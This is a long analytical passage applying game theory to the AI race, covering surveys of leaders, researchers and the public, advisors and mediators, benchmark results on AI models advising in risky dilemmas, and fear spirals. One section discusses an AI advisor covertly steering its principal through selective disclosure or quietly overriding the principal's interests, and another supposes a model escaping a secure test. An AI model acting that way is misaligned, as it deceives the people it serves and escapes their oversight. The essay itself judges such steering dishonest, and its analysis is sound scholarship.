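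The administration acts more cautiously than it talks. Nolan reports that in the two months before the July statement, the administration had restricted several of the most advanced American models. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. The administration would have had little reason to hold back American companies' products if it wanted speed above all else. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei applauded in his sequel.

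### The Chinese government

China's public response was hostile, but mostly to Amodei's treatment of China. The most widely repeated phrase, "Cold War playbook", comes from an editorial in the state-run Global Times, which said the essay was full of provisions to contain China. The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

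The commerce ministry more bluntly called the essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony", as Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Global Times also interviewed Chinese researchers, including the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who objected that Amodei accepts the need to cooperate with China on pacing while asking for chip restrictions that would slow China down.

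Any government could reasonably raise this objection, however it ranks the outcomes. If both countries slow their research but only one can buy the best chips, the other is being asked to accept something close to S, in which it restrains itself while its rival gets ahead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, putting Beijing's side to Castillo and Chan, asked what cooperation would look like if America wants help with safety but restricts access to computing power.

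There is some evidence that China would consider restraint on equal terms. Xi has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security wants faster progress on a system for managing its security risks. The report described by Fudan University also favours a joint pause. But statements like these are not offers to accept restraint. In remarks carried by Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Guo called for the "open and inclusive development" of AI but did not say whether development should be slower.

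China's position in the race gives it a reason to favor a real halt. Anthropic describes the democracies as well ahead in computing power, with Chinese laboratories not far behind in model quality. A side that expects to lose should be more willing than the leader to stop the race for good, but less willing to accept a pace that locks in the leader's advantage. The Chinese reaction to Amodei fits that pattern, but it would also fit a government that just wanted to keep building.

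### Researchers and the public

Surveys can ask people about their preferences directly, and one large survey of AI researchers came close to the ideal question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the fear of falling behind. The answers were:

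| Preferred speed | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

About 38% of the researchers preferred faster progress for everyone, slightly more than the 35% who preferred slower progress. About 65% did not want a general slowdown, counting those who liked the current speed. By this measure, Deadlock preferences were common among researchers, and far more common than company heads' public statements would suggest.

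But the survey dates from late 2023, and AI has changed a lot since. Amodei says that a slowdown made little sense then and is necessary now, so he might have moved from one end of the table towards the other. Someone who wanted "somewhat faster" progress in 2023 may well think that the industry is already moving faster than that. The respondents had published at leading AI conferences, and many did not work at the companies that set the pace. The July statement suggests that opinion inside those companies has shifted towards caution, but its signatories were self-selected, so it doesn't measure the size of the shift.

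The American public is much less divided. In the Pew survey of February 2026 cited earlier, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Some of the other 35% may be content with the current pace and oppose a slowdown, but even if all of them did, opponents would make up only 37% of the public. The question did not mention rivals, so a few of the 63% might still want America to race if China did.

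Comparable figures on pace are harder to find for China. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. This shows more enthusiasm for AI in China, but people can be enthusiastic about AI without wanting a race. Amodei, for example, expects enormous benefits from AI and wants to slow down.

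### Campaign money

Opponents of AI regulation have spent heavily on American politics. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future, a network of political committees, was starting with more than $100 million to influence the 2026 midterm elections. Its backers included a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports candidates who favour safeguards.

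These sums are weak evidence of who is in Deadlock. Leading the Future says it wants a single national framework in place of differing state laws. A conditional racer could want the same thing, because a state law restrains some companies while their foreign rivals carry on. A donor can also oppose a law because it is badly written or expensive to obey. The sums also depend on how rich the donors are and how much they have at stake, so a hundred million dollars may represent the views of very few people.

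OpenAI's preferences appear different depending on which of its leaders one looks at. Brockman helped to fund opponents of regulation, while Altman, who runs the company, supports mandatory national safety requirements and a slower pace.

### How many confirmed and possible racers?

The clearest confirmed cases are accelerationists such as Andreessen, Verdon and bayeslord. They have influence and, in Andreessen's case, a great deal of money, but none of them runs a leading laboratory. For the other groups, the evidence supports only wide ranges:

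| Group | Confirmed unconditional racers | Confirmed and possible together |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of five American developers, on a slower pace | 0 of 5 | At least 1 of 5 (Zuckerberg) |
| The same five, on an indefinite halt | 1 of 5 (Amodei) | Up to 5 of 5 |
| American and Chinese governments | 0 of 2 | Up to 2 of 2 |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | 38% | Up to 65% |
| American public, February 2026 | 2% | Up to 37% |

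Of the five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta), none is confirmed to prefer racing to a slower pace for everyone, and only Meta is a possible case. Weighting them by computing power would leave the confirmed share at zero and make the possible share depend mainly on how much computing power Meta owns. One possible racer among the five is a minimum, because developers that say they support a slower pace could be insincere. Outside the five, Jensen Huang, who heads the chip supplier Nvidia, may also prefer racing.

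Of the two governments, the American one is more likely to be in Deadlock over a permanent halt, because the United States leads the race and its president dismisses the danger. The figure for researchers is the least reliable guide to current views. The share who prefer faster progress for everyone has probably fallen since 2023, but even if it had halved, it would still be nearly one in five.

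## Why does advice about what others want make no difference?

Suppose every company and government in the race had an honest AI advisor that served its wishes and knew how every rival ranked the four outcomes. Conditional racers could then find out which rivals would also welcome a halt. An unconditional racer would learn this too, but it would have no reason to change its choice, because it does not race out of fear of what others want.

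### What the knowledge is worth in each game

Before asking for advice, the actor believes the rival will show restraint with probability q. The table uses q = 0.4 and treats the ranks from 1 to 4 as amounts. The advisor works out what the rival will do and tells the actor before the actor chooses.

| Actor's game | Expected payoff from restraining | Expected payoff from racing | Best choice after advice | Average gain from advice |
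|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 2.2 | 2.4 | Do what the rival does | 0.4 |
| Chicken | 2.4 | 2.2 | Do the opposite | 0.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.8 | 2.8 | Race | 0 |
| Deadlock | 1.4 | 3.4 | Race | 0 |

In the stag hunt, an actor without advice races and expects a payoff of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4. With advice, it matches the rival's choice and expects 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. Advice would be especially useful in the perceptual dilemma that Plous described, where both sides want mutual restraint but each wrongly believes that the other would rather arm alone.

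An honest advisor is more useful here than a rival's promise, because a rival would gain by promising restraint whatever it planned to do. If it intends to race, it gets 3 if the actor restrains and only 2 if the actor doesn't. But in a stag hunt, even an actor that knows a rival's preferences perfectly may not be able to predict its choice, because a rival that wants a joint halt will still race if it doubts that the actor will restrain. Each side needs reassurance that the other will restrain, and needs to know that the other has been reassured too.

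In chicken, advice is just as valuable, but it can encourage racing, because an actor that learns its rival will back down should race. The advisor helps the two avoid a collision by settling which one yields.

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, an actor may be glad to learn that its rival would also prefer a mutual halt, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. The same is true in Deadlock, where the actor doesn't even want a mutual halt.

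### Why the value is exactly zero

Racing instead of restraining gains an actor T − R if the rival restrains and P − S if the rival races. Its expected gain from racing is therefore

q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S).

In the prisoner's dilemma and in Deadlock, both differences are positive, so any average of them is also positive. Racing is therefore the better choice for every q from 0 to 1. The value of information is how much learning it before choosing improves the expected payoff. Here the actor makes the same choice after every possible report, so the information is worth nothing to it.

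The argument also works with many rivals. If there are five, each case describes what all five do. If racing is better for an actor in every case, it is also better on average, however likely the actor thinks each case is. University of Helsinki lecture notes on game theory express the idea as a rule that rational players choose only actions that are a best response to something the others might do.

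This result applies only to the choice between racing and restraining. An unconditional racer may still want to know its rivals' plans to decide how many chips to buy or which product to launch first. The proof also assumes that rivals will not react later to what the actor does, and that the actor learns nothing new about its own payoffs.

### What a trusted mediator can do

A mediator might seem more powerful than separate advisors because it can coordinate both sides. Game theorists study such mediators through correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The mediator picks a combination of actions at random, using odds that everybody knows, and privately tells each player only its own action. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. In *Setting and equilibria*, Farina (2024) describes the mediator as able to recommend behaviour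 but not enforce it.

Such a mediator can help in chicken. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide which actor races and tells the other to restrain. The actor chosen to race gets 4 by obeying and 3 by disobeying, while the other gets 2 by obeying and 1 by disobeying. Both obey, and each expects an average of 3. If they instead chose independently, each racing half the time, each would expect 2.5, and both would race in a quarter of cases.

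In Deadlock, the mediator cannot persuade anyone to restrain. Let x be the probability that it tells both actors to restrain, and y the probability that it tells A to restrain and B to race. When A hears the recommendation to restrain, it will obey only if

x(R − T) + y(S − P) ≥ 0.

Both R − T and S − P are negative, so the condition holds only if x and y are both zero, meaning that the mediator never recommends restraint to A. The same result holds in the prisoner's dilemma. *On the Geometry of Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (2017) states that in all two-player, two-choice games, no correlated equilibrium uses a strictly dominated action, which is one that does worse than the alternative whatever the other player does.

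Asking A to promise obedience before it hears the recommendation would not help. If B follows the mediator's recommendation, A does better by ignoring its own and always racing. Adding more stages doesn't help either. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) restricts what its mediator may recommend, because no player has an incentive to take a strictly dominated action.

A mediator that knows more than the players can have more influence. Bergemann and Morris's *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (2016) considers a designer who chooses what players learn but cannot change the game or force their actions. In its main example, a depositor thinks a bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. If staying with the bank is worth 0.9 when it is solvent and −1 when it is not, and withdrawing is worth 0, a depositor who learns nothing more will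 withdraw.

A regulator wants to prevent this. It commits to issuing a warning in one-tenth of the cases where the bank is insolvent, and a reassurance in all other cases. A depositor who hears the reassurance is only just willing to stay, even though they know the regulator's rule. The chance of a withdrawal falls from 100% to 5%.

The regulator succeeds because the depositor's best choice depends on whether the bank is solvent, which the depositor doesn't know. If withdrawing were better either way, no warning or reassurance would matter. Similarly, information about rivals' wishes makes no difference to an actor that would race whatever its rivals did, but information about the danger of AI may still change that actor's choice. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, define the subject as the study of how far information alone can influence behaviour in games with uncertain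 payoffs.

### A deal that both want, or no deal at all

Knowing what rivals want doesn't change any choice in either the prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock, but the advisor can suggest something better only in the prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, where winning is worth 10, losing −4 and catastrophe −90, mutual racing is worth −1.65 to each side when the risk of catastrophe is 5%, while mutual restraint is worth 0. The advisors on both sides can therefore propose a binding halt that makes each principal better off by 1.65. Because they know the other side wants it too, they can start work on verification instead of arguing about motives.

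At a risk of 2%, mutual racing is worth 1.14 to each principal and the game is Deadlock. A binding halt would leave each of them worse off by 1.14. An advisor that correctly understood its principal's wishes and served them would therefore recommend against signing.

An advisor might propose a coin toss to decide which side may race alone. In this example, racing alone is worth 8.00 and restraining alone is worth −5.72, so the coin toss is worth 1.14 on average. An open race is worth the same, because in the model a mutual race is already an even lottery with one winner. The coin toss could appeal to both sides if racing together wasted money, but one of them would still race. An agreement on mutual restraint needs something that changes the payoffs, such as a payment or a penalty.

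Repeating the game gives the advisor more to work with, but only in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each actor restrains until the other races, then races forever. Let d be the weight that an actor gives to the next round compared with this one, between 0 and 1. Steady restraint is better than cheating once and racing from then on if

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the ranks used earlier, the right-hand side is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5 in a prisoner's dilemma, so fairly patient actors can sustain restraint. An advisor's knowledge of the rival is now useful, because opening with restraint may benefit the actor if the rival is a patient conditional racer but is wasted on an unconditional racer.

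In Deadlock, the right-hand side is (4 − 2)/(4 − 3) = 2, which is more than d can ever be. The required weight exceeds 1 whenever P is above R, because T − R is then larger than T − P.

### When a rival's wish is evidence of danger

A rival's wish to stop can still matter if it reveals something about the actor's own prospects. For instance, a laboratory might ask for a halt because its latest model escaped from a secure test. Its competitors would learn that the laboratory wants to stop and, more importantly, that systems like their own may be harder to control than they thought.

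Suppose an actor thinks there is a 95% chance that the risk of catastrophe is 1% and a 5% chance that it is 21%. Its average estimate is 2%. A well-informed rival now asks for a halt. The actor thinks the rival would ask for one 80% of the time if the risk were high, but only 8% of the time if it were low. The actor should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that the risk is high from 5% to about 34%, and its average estimate of the risk to about 8%.

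A second, less informed rival then makes the same request. If it would have done so 45% of the time in the high-risk case and 20% in the low-risk case, and it reached its view independently, the average estimate should rise to about 12%. The payoffs in the running example change as follows:

| Estimated risk p | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.00 | 0 | 1.14 | −5.72 | Deadlock |
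| 8% | 2.00 | 0 | −4.44 | −10.88 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 12% | −2.00 | 0 | −8.16 | −14.32 | Stag hunt |

At 8%, the actor still races if there is no agreement, but it would now sign a binding halt. At 12%, it would hold back voluntarily if it trusted its rival to do the same, so knowing what the rival wants becomes useful again, as in any stag hunt. Information about danger can therefore change which deals an actor would accept before it changes how the actor behaves without a deal.

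The advisor needs to know why a rival wants to stop. A rival that is behind may want a halt because it expects to lose, which is little evidence of danger. Two rivals may both be reacting to the same failed test, so the actor should not count their requests as separate evidence. And a rival that expected others to read its request as a warning might exaggerate the danger to slow them down. An advisor that knew the real reasons could pass on the evidence and leave out the exaggeration.

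Honest information can also favour racing. If good safety research lowered an actor's estimate from 5% to 2%, it would turn a conditional racer into an unconditional one. A treaty that both sides had wanted could then lose its support, even though the advisor had done its job well.

### Facts and values

Some people hope that AI advisors will make restraint easier by helping everyone understand the facts. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines advisors that people have good reason to trust because they use reliable methods and avoid deceiving themselves. The advisors also share enough common ground to trust one another's reasoning. Goldhaber argues that they would advise against an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, if and only if it was a real danger, and that humanity could coordinate around this advice.

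Advice would help greatly when Deadlock comes from underestimating a risk. But other obstacles remain even when actors agree on the facts. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, on the Alignment Forum, cites climate change, where scientific consensus on dire consequences has not produced enough coordinated action. Political systems can be slow, and short-term interests can capture them. Everyone in a prisoner's dilemma may agree about the danger and still need a way to enforce a deal.

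Facts also cannot settle how bad an outcome is. Suppose two actors agree that the risk of losing control of AI is 12%. The first values that outcome at −90 and is in a stag hunt, as the table shows. The second values it at −10 because it believes that AI would be a worthy successor to humanity. For the second actor, T is 7.60, P is 1.44, R is 0 and S is −4.72. This ordering is Deadlock, so the second actor could accept every safety finding and still prefer to race.

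One way to separate the two kinds of preference is to ask whether the actor would keep the preference after agreeing with its opponents about all the facts. Many preferences mix the two. A person who wants AI soon because it will cure diseases makes a factual claim about medicine and a judgment about how much present lives matter relative to future generations.

The wish to hand decisions to AI also rests partly on factual claims and partly on values. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing control to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, since humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. An advisor could test much of this by checking whether a particular system is aligned and whether it decides better than the people it would replace, but research could not settle how much people should value governing themselves.

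### What AI models advise

*GT-HarmBench*, released in February 2026, provides some evidence on how real AI models behave as advisors. It asked 15 models to recommend actions in 1,535 risky situations. Pepijn Cobben and colleagues built the situations from a repository of AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using GPT-5.1 to match each risk to suitable games and write the stories. Each story described the consequences in words, from one side's point of view. The same model advised both sides separately, and its pair of answers counted as a success if it gave the two sides the highest total payoff.

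The models succeeded in 61% of cases. Both sides showed restraint in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. The success rate was 57% in the stag hunts and 77% in chicken. Results varied widely between models. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus produced mutual restraint 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%.

These results suggest that the models were not simply maximising their principal's payoff. Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded less often in the stag hunt (70%), where restraint is the best reply to restraint, than in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing always gives the higher payoff. GPT-5.2 also succeeded less often in the stag hunt (31%) than in the prisoner's dilemma (59%). The models may have been responding to the moral content of the stories or to the risk that the other actor would race.

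The models' advice changed with how the games were presented. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the success rate in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, Claude 4.5 Opus no longer produced any mutual restraint in the prisoner's dilemma, and across models both sides raced in about 91% of cases. The four models whose written reasoning was analyzed appealed to the principal's own payoff more often when they failed, and to everyone's welfare more often when they succeeded.

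Cobben and colleagues also tried adding messages, contracts, penalties, payments and a mediator, using six of the models. The mediator helped most, raising the success rate by 31 points. The result that no mediator can make a player follow a dominated recommendation still holds, because it concerns players who maximise their own payoffs. The researchers told the models in the prompt that a respected expert had recommended the jointly best action. A model could succeed by deferring to the expert, so the improvement doesn't show that a mediator could restrain a company that wanted to race.

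Contracts and messages backfired in the game of chicken. Each model was told that the other had committed or promised to yield, and often did not yield itself. Collisions rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. This is the expected effect of honest information in chicken when each side learns that the other will back down.

*GT-HarmBench* did not test Deadlock. It covers six of the 12 symmetric two-player, two-choice games in which no player is indifferent between outcomes. It leaves out the other six, including Deadlock, as less-studied variations on the same tensions, but it also notes that Deadlock has no cooperation dilemma.

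Adding Deadlock would require a different measure of success. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the two players get a total of 6 if both race and 4 if both hold back. Advice to race would therefore count as correct under the present scoring, even in a story where the race endangered everyone else. A better test would check whether the model mentioned the harm to outsiders and asked what the principal's preference was based on. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may advise differently.

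### Should an advisor challenge its principal's values?

An advisor that only serves its principal's wishes will help an unconditional racer to race, but there are good reasons to want more from it. People often hold values they have not examined. Someone who welcomes AI as humanity's successor, for example, may never have considered what would be lost if that AI had no experiences, and a good human advisor would raise the point. The principal's payoffs also leave out the people who would share the danger but have no say, and the advisor may be the only participant in the decision with a reason to mention them.

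But an advisor that tries to change leaders' values could do great harm. If many leaders relied on the same model, whoever trained it could influence all of them at once. The head of a company would also have reason to distrust a rival's model on how fast to move, since the rival might benefit if the company slowed down. Leaders who disliked the pressure could switch to a more obedient advisor, which would leave the most determined racers with the least critical advice.

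An advisor could also steer its principal without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to reveal, as the regulator does in the banking example. That would no longer be honest advice, even if the cause was good. An advisor that quietly recommends restraint against its principal's interests can leave the principal exposed to rivals who don't hold back. In *GT-HarmBench*, when Claude 4.5 Opus faced other models instead of itself, its success rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 44 points, mostly because it held back while they did not.

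The most defensible course is for the advisor to challenge the principal openly. It can give its reasons, describe the harm to others and point out where the principal's values conflict, while leaving the principal free to disagree. It could also decline to help with something gravely harmful, which is different from trying to change the principal's values without their knowledge.

An open challenge would need to persuade the principal only partly. The actor who valued the loss of human control at −10, and put its probability at 12%, would move from Deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma if it came to value that loss below −22. Its advisor could then start looking for a binding deal.

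## How do a few such actors change what everyone else does?

Rivals of an unconditional racer have good reason to want information about it, although it has no use for information about what they want. An actor that would gladly join a mutual halt may race because it suspects that one competitor would refuse. If enough actors share that suspicion, they may all race even though almost all would prefer to stop.

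### How much suspicion is enough?

Take an actor with the stag-hunt preferences that Katzke and Futerman attribute to states, so that its best choice is to match its rival's. Let q be the probability that the rival is an unconditional racer, and assume for now that any other rival would restrain. The actor can then expect (1 − q)R + qS from restraining and (1 − q)T + qP from racing. The two are equal when

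q = (R − T)/((R − T) + (P − S)).

Here R − T is the cost of racing needlessly against a rival that would have held back, and P − S is the cost of holding back while the rival races. If q is above this break-even level, the actor should race. In the running example (winning worth 10, losing −4 and catastrophe −90), the level depends heavily on the risk of catastrophe:

| Risk of catastrophe | R − T | P − S | Break-even q |
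|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.00 | 6.23 | 14% |
| 15% | 5.00 | 5.95 | 46% |
| 20% | 10.00 | 5.60 | 64% |

At a risk of 11%, about a 14% chance of facing an unconditional racer is enough to make racing the better choice. At a risk of 20%, the chance must be 64%, because the harm from racing needlessly is ten times as great. Fear of losing lowers these thresholds. If losing were as bad as winning is good (L = −10), they would fall to 10% and 56%.

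*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that once two stag-hunt players are sure that the other will cooperate, a treaty between them needs only verification and assurance, not enforcement. But they may have to be very sure. At a risk of 11%, each must be at least 86% confident that the other will cooperate.

Without a binding agreement, q should also include rivals with the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, since they race whatever the actor does.

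The formula also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. In the earlier variant, where each side's AI carries its own risk, restraint is always the best choice when that risk is above 10%, so an unconditional racer would not draw anyone else into the race.

### How fear spreads from one actor to the next

The break-even formula assumed that every other rival was sure to hold back, but these rivals have doubts of their own and may race because of them. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) analyzes where such doubts can lead.

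In their model, two governments each decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that holds back while the other builds loses d. A government that builds takes a loss c, which can be financial, political or moral, and gains a small advantage μ (mu) if the other holds back. In the notation used for the AI race, T = μ − c, R = 0, P = −c and S = −d.

Each government knows its own cost of building but not the other's. The loss d is larger than any possible cost, so either government would build if it were certain the other would. A government whose cost is below μ builds whatever the other does.

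Suppose that d is 10, μ is 0.4, and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Fear then spreads in steps:

1. The 5% of governments with costs below 0.4 always build.
2. Other governments see at least a 5% chance that their rival will build. That is enough to make a government build if its own cost is below 0.88 (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10), so the share that builds rises to 11%.
3. An 11% chance is enough for governments with costs below about 1.46, which raises the share to 18%.
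4. The share goes on rising, to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%.

These steps describe how two rational governments reason before they choose, so no time passes between the steps. Both governments are certain to build, even though 95% of governments would like it best if neither did.

The result depends on how governments' costs are distributed. Let F(c) be the share of governments with costs of c or less. Everyone builds if F(c) × d is at least as large as c for every possible cost c. This means that at each cost level, there must be enough governments with lower costs to alarm those just above. If this condition holds, everyone builds, no matter how rare the governments that always build are.

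Restraint can survive if μ, the share of governments that always build, is small enough and there is a large gap between their costs and everyone else's. Suppose that 5% of governments always build and all the others have costs between 4 and 8. A 5% chance of facing a government that always builds alarms only governments with costs below 0.88. None of the others have costs that low, so the fear doesn't spread. The spiral therefore requires wide uncertainty about how strongly the other side dislikes racing, with no large gap between aggressive and peaceful governments. The range of company heads' views on slowing AI suggests that there may be no such gap among them, but nobody has measured it.

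Strictly speaking, the governments that always build in this model have prisoner's dilemma preferences, because even they would rather neither side built than both. A Deadlock player would have a negative cost of building. It would start the same spiral, but it would not want a binding treaty.

Repeating the game can stop the spiral. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, models governments that fear setting off a race as well as being left behind, and finds that the first fear can restrain even aggressive governments. He offers this as one explanation for why far fewer countries than expected acquired nuclear weapons after the Second World War. In his model, cooperation is less likely when a larger share of governments would never arm, because aggressive governments then expect less retaliation. The fear of setting off a race does not restrain a Deadlock player, however.

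Anthropic may have taken one step in such a spiral in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The old policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, then asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic could not.

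The competitors may have been conditional racers themselves, and a company has commercial reasons to drop a costly promise. Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to build on what had worked and to be more transparent. Still, the executive's remark follows the reasoning of someone willing to accept restraint who expects others to race.

### How talk can restore restraint

A government could try to stop the spiral by announcing that it is peaceful. The difficulty is that an aggressive government would make the same announcement. Economists use the term cheap talk for statements like this, which cost nothing and bind nobody. Baliga and Sjöström show that cheap talk can nevertheless work. Before choosing, each government says either "Dove" or "Hawk":

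- Governments with very low costs, including those that always build, say Dove so that the other side will lower its guard.
- Governments with slightly higher costs say Hawk. They care most about matching the other side's choice, and saying Hawk lets them know what it will be.
- The peaceful majority says Dove.

If both governments say Hawk, neither builds. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both build. If both say Dove, the peaceful governments hold back and those with very low costs build.

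The fairly tough governments identify themselves by saying Hawk. When both sides say Dove, that leaves only a few aggressive governments and many peaceful ones, with none in between, so fear cannot spread from the first group to the second.

Suppose that only one government in 1,000 always builds (μ = 0.008) and that the other figures stay the same. Without talk, both governments are still certain to build. With talk, the paper's equations imply that neither builds in 86% of pairings, one builds alone in 10%, and both build in 4%. If four governments in 1,000 always build, the chance that neither builds falls to 75%. A very small number of aggressive actors can therefore do a good deal of damage even when talk works.

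Under this arrangement, peaceful governments sometimes trust the wrong partner. Baliga and Sjöström prove that no cheap talk can prevent this unless a race is certain anyway. Their example of an insincere dove is Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35% of Britain's but did not intend to comply. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests may have come from sincere doves on both sides. Public support for pacing AI could likewise be useful even if some of it is insincere, provided such cases are rare.

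### Can public provocation start a race?

*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) adds an extremist to a similar game between two leaders, A and B. The extremist knows A's true preferences, which B does not, but can only make public statements. A provocateur is an extremist who wants A to be aggressive whatever B does, which the model represents as a negative cost of aggression. The provocateur therefore ranks the outcomes T > P > R > S, which is Deadlock.

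Provocation works as follows:

1. The provocateur makes an inflammatory statement only when A is wavering, meaning that A would hold back if left alone but would turn aggressive if it expected B to do so.
2. B understands this. It takes the statement as a sign that A is about to turn aggressive, and turns aggressive too unless it is a leader who never would.
3. A expects B's reaction, and therefore does what the provocateur wanted.

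The provocateur also does harm by staying silent, because B can then infer that A is not wavering. Many waverers would have held back, so ruling them out makes it more likely that A was aggressive all along. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the dog that did not bark in a Sherlock Holmes story. Both leaders are more aggressive than they would be without the provocateur, and both are worse off whatever their preferences.

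Accelerationists share the provocateur's ranking, but most of their rhetoric does not fit the mechanism. They praise speed whatever a government is about to decide, so B learns nothing about A from what they say. The provocateur in the model has a reason to stay silent sometimes, because it would like B to hold back, while an accelerationist who wants every country to race does not. Andreessen is closer to the model on this point, since he fears Chinese dominance.

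The speaker must also know something about A that B does not. An anonymous writer online probably doesn't, but an adviser to a president might. The closest match in AI would therefore be a well-placed adviser who began publicly denouncing a foreign rival just when the president was considering a deal. The method would fail against a rival that tends to back down when threatened, as players do in chicken, because only an extremist who wants peace can influence the outcome of that kind of game.

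A government's own slogans are a different case. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that the White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". In the model, this is a statement by A itself. Chinese officials could reasonably treat the title as evidence of what America wants, though a conditional racer might also have chosen it.

Rhetoric may matter even when it carries no inside information. In *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2025) tested third-party messages in a laboratory. The senders did not use the messages strategically, although theory predicts they should. Hawkish messages still made players more likely to act hawkishly, and dovish messages made them less likely to. If governments and companies respond as the participants did, accelerationist slogans could encourage racing even when they aren't used strategically, and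 calls for restraint could discourage it.

### From two actors to six

Suppose six actors could each build advanced AI, and each has a 10% chance of being an unconditional racer. If these chances are independent, the probability that all six are willing to restrain themselves is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If each actor's chance of being an unconditional racer is 20%, that probability falls to 26%. A halt that needs everyone can therefore be more likely to fail than to succeed, even when each actor is 80% likely to want it.

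Independence is a strong assumption, because the actors read the same research and some share investors. If all six always held the same view, the probability that all were willing would be 90% or 80%.

A willing actor with more rivals must also be more confident in each of them before it holds back. If everyone who races has an equal chance of winning and the risk is 11%, an actor with one rival should hold back only if that rival has less than a 14% chance of racing regardless. With five rivals, the limit is about 3% for each. At a risk of 20%, the limit is 64% with one rival and about 20% with five.

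People in experiments react to uncooperative partners in a similar way. In *One bad apple?*, De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) identified which participants were selfish and which were conditional cooperators, who would cooperate if others did, then put them in groups that could contribute to a shared benefit. The selfish players contributed less, and the more of them a group had, the less its conditional cooperators contributed.

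However, a single hold-out can undo a halt only if it can reach the frontier alone. Suppose the other five form a coalition, count a win by any member as a win for all, and would be certain to beat the hold-out in a race. At a risk of 11%, racing is worth −1 to them, while holding back is worth −13.46 if the hold-out finishes. They should therefore hold back if the hold-out's chance of finishing during the halt is below about 7%. At a risk of 20%, they should hold back if that chance is below 47%. If the hold-out might beat them in a race, racing is worth less to them and both thresholds are higher.

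The number of actors willing to stop matters less than what the unwilling ones can do by themselves. A company that depends on copying the leaders' models would probably make little progress once the leaders stopped, so a coalition without it could be enough. A company with its own researchers and large data centres would be a much greater threat.

### The most optimistic actor decides for everyone

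A hold-out may have the same values as everyone else but be wrong about the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. All want what is best for the world. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one thinks the benefits outweigh them and goes ahead, which changes the climate for all twenty.

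Suppose the true value of going ahead is −1, and each actor's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would wrongly think the value is positive 16% of the time. With six independent actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 65%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if no one is selfish or biased, because the actor with the highest estimate decides for everyone.

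If six AI laboratories had the same values, the one most eager to race would probably be the one that had most underestimated the risk. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that such an actor correct for its unusual optimism. In one of their examples, it should act only if its estimate of the value of acting is above 0.54 when two actors could go ahead, and above 1 when four could. The group could also decide by majority vote.

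A vote works only if everyone accepts the result. Bostrom and colleagues consider five nations deciding whether to carry out a climate project, where one nation will go ahead whatever the outcome. They suggest it may be unfair to let that nation vote. An actor that would race regardless of what others do would pose the same problem in talks about an AI halt, since it could shape limits it had no intention of accepting.

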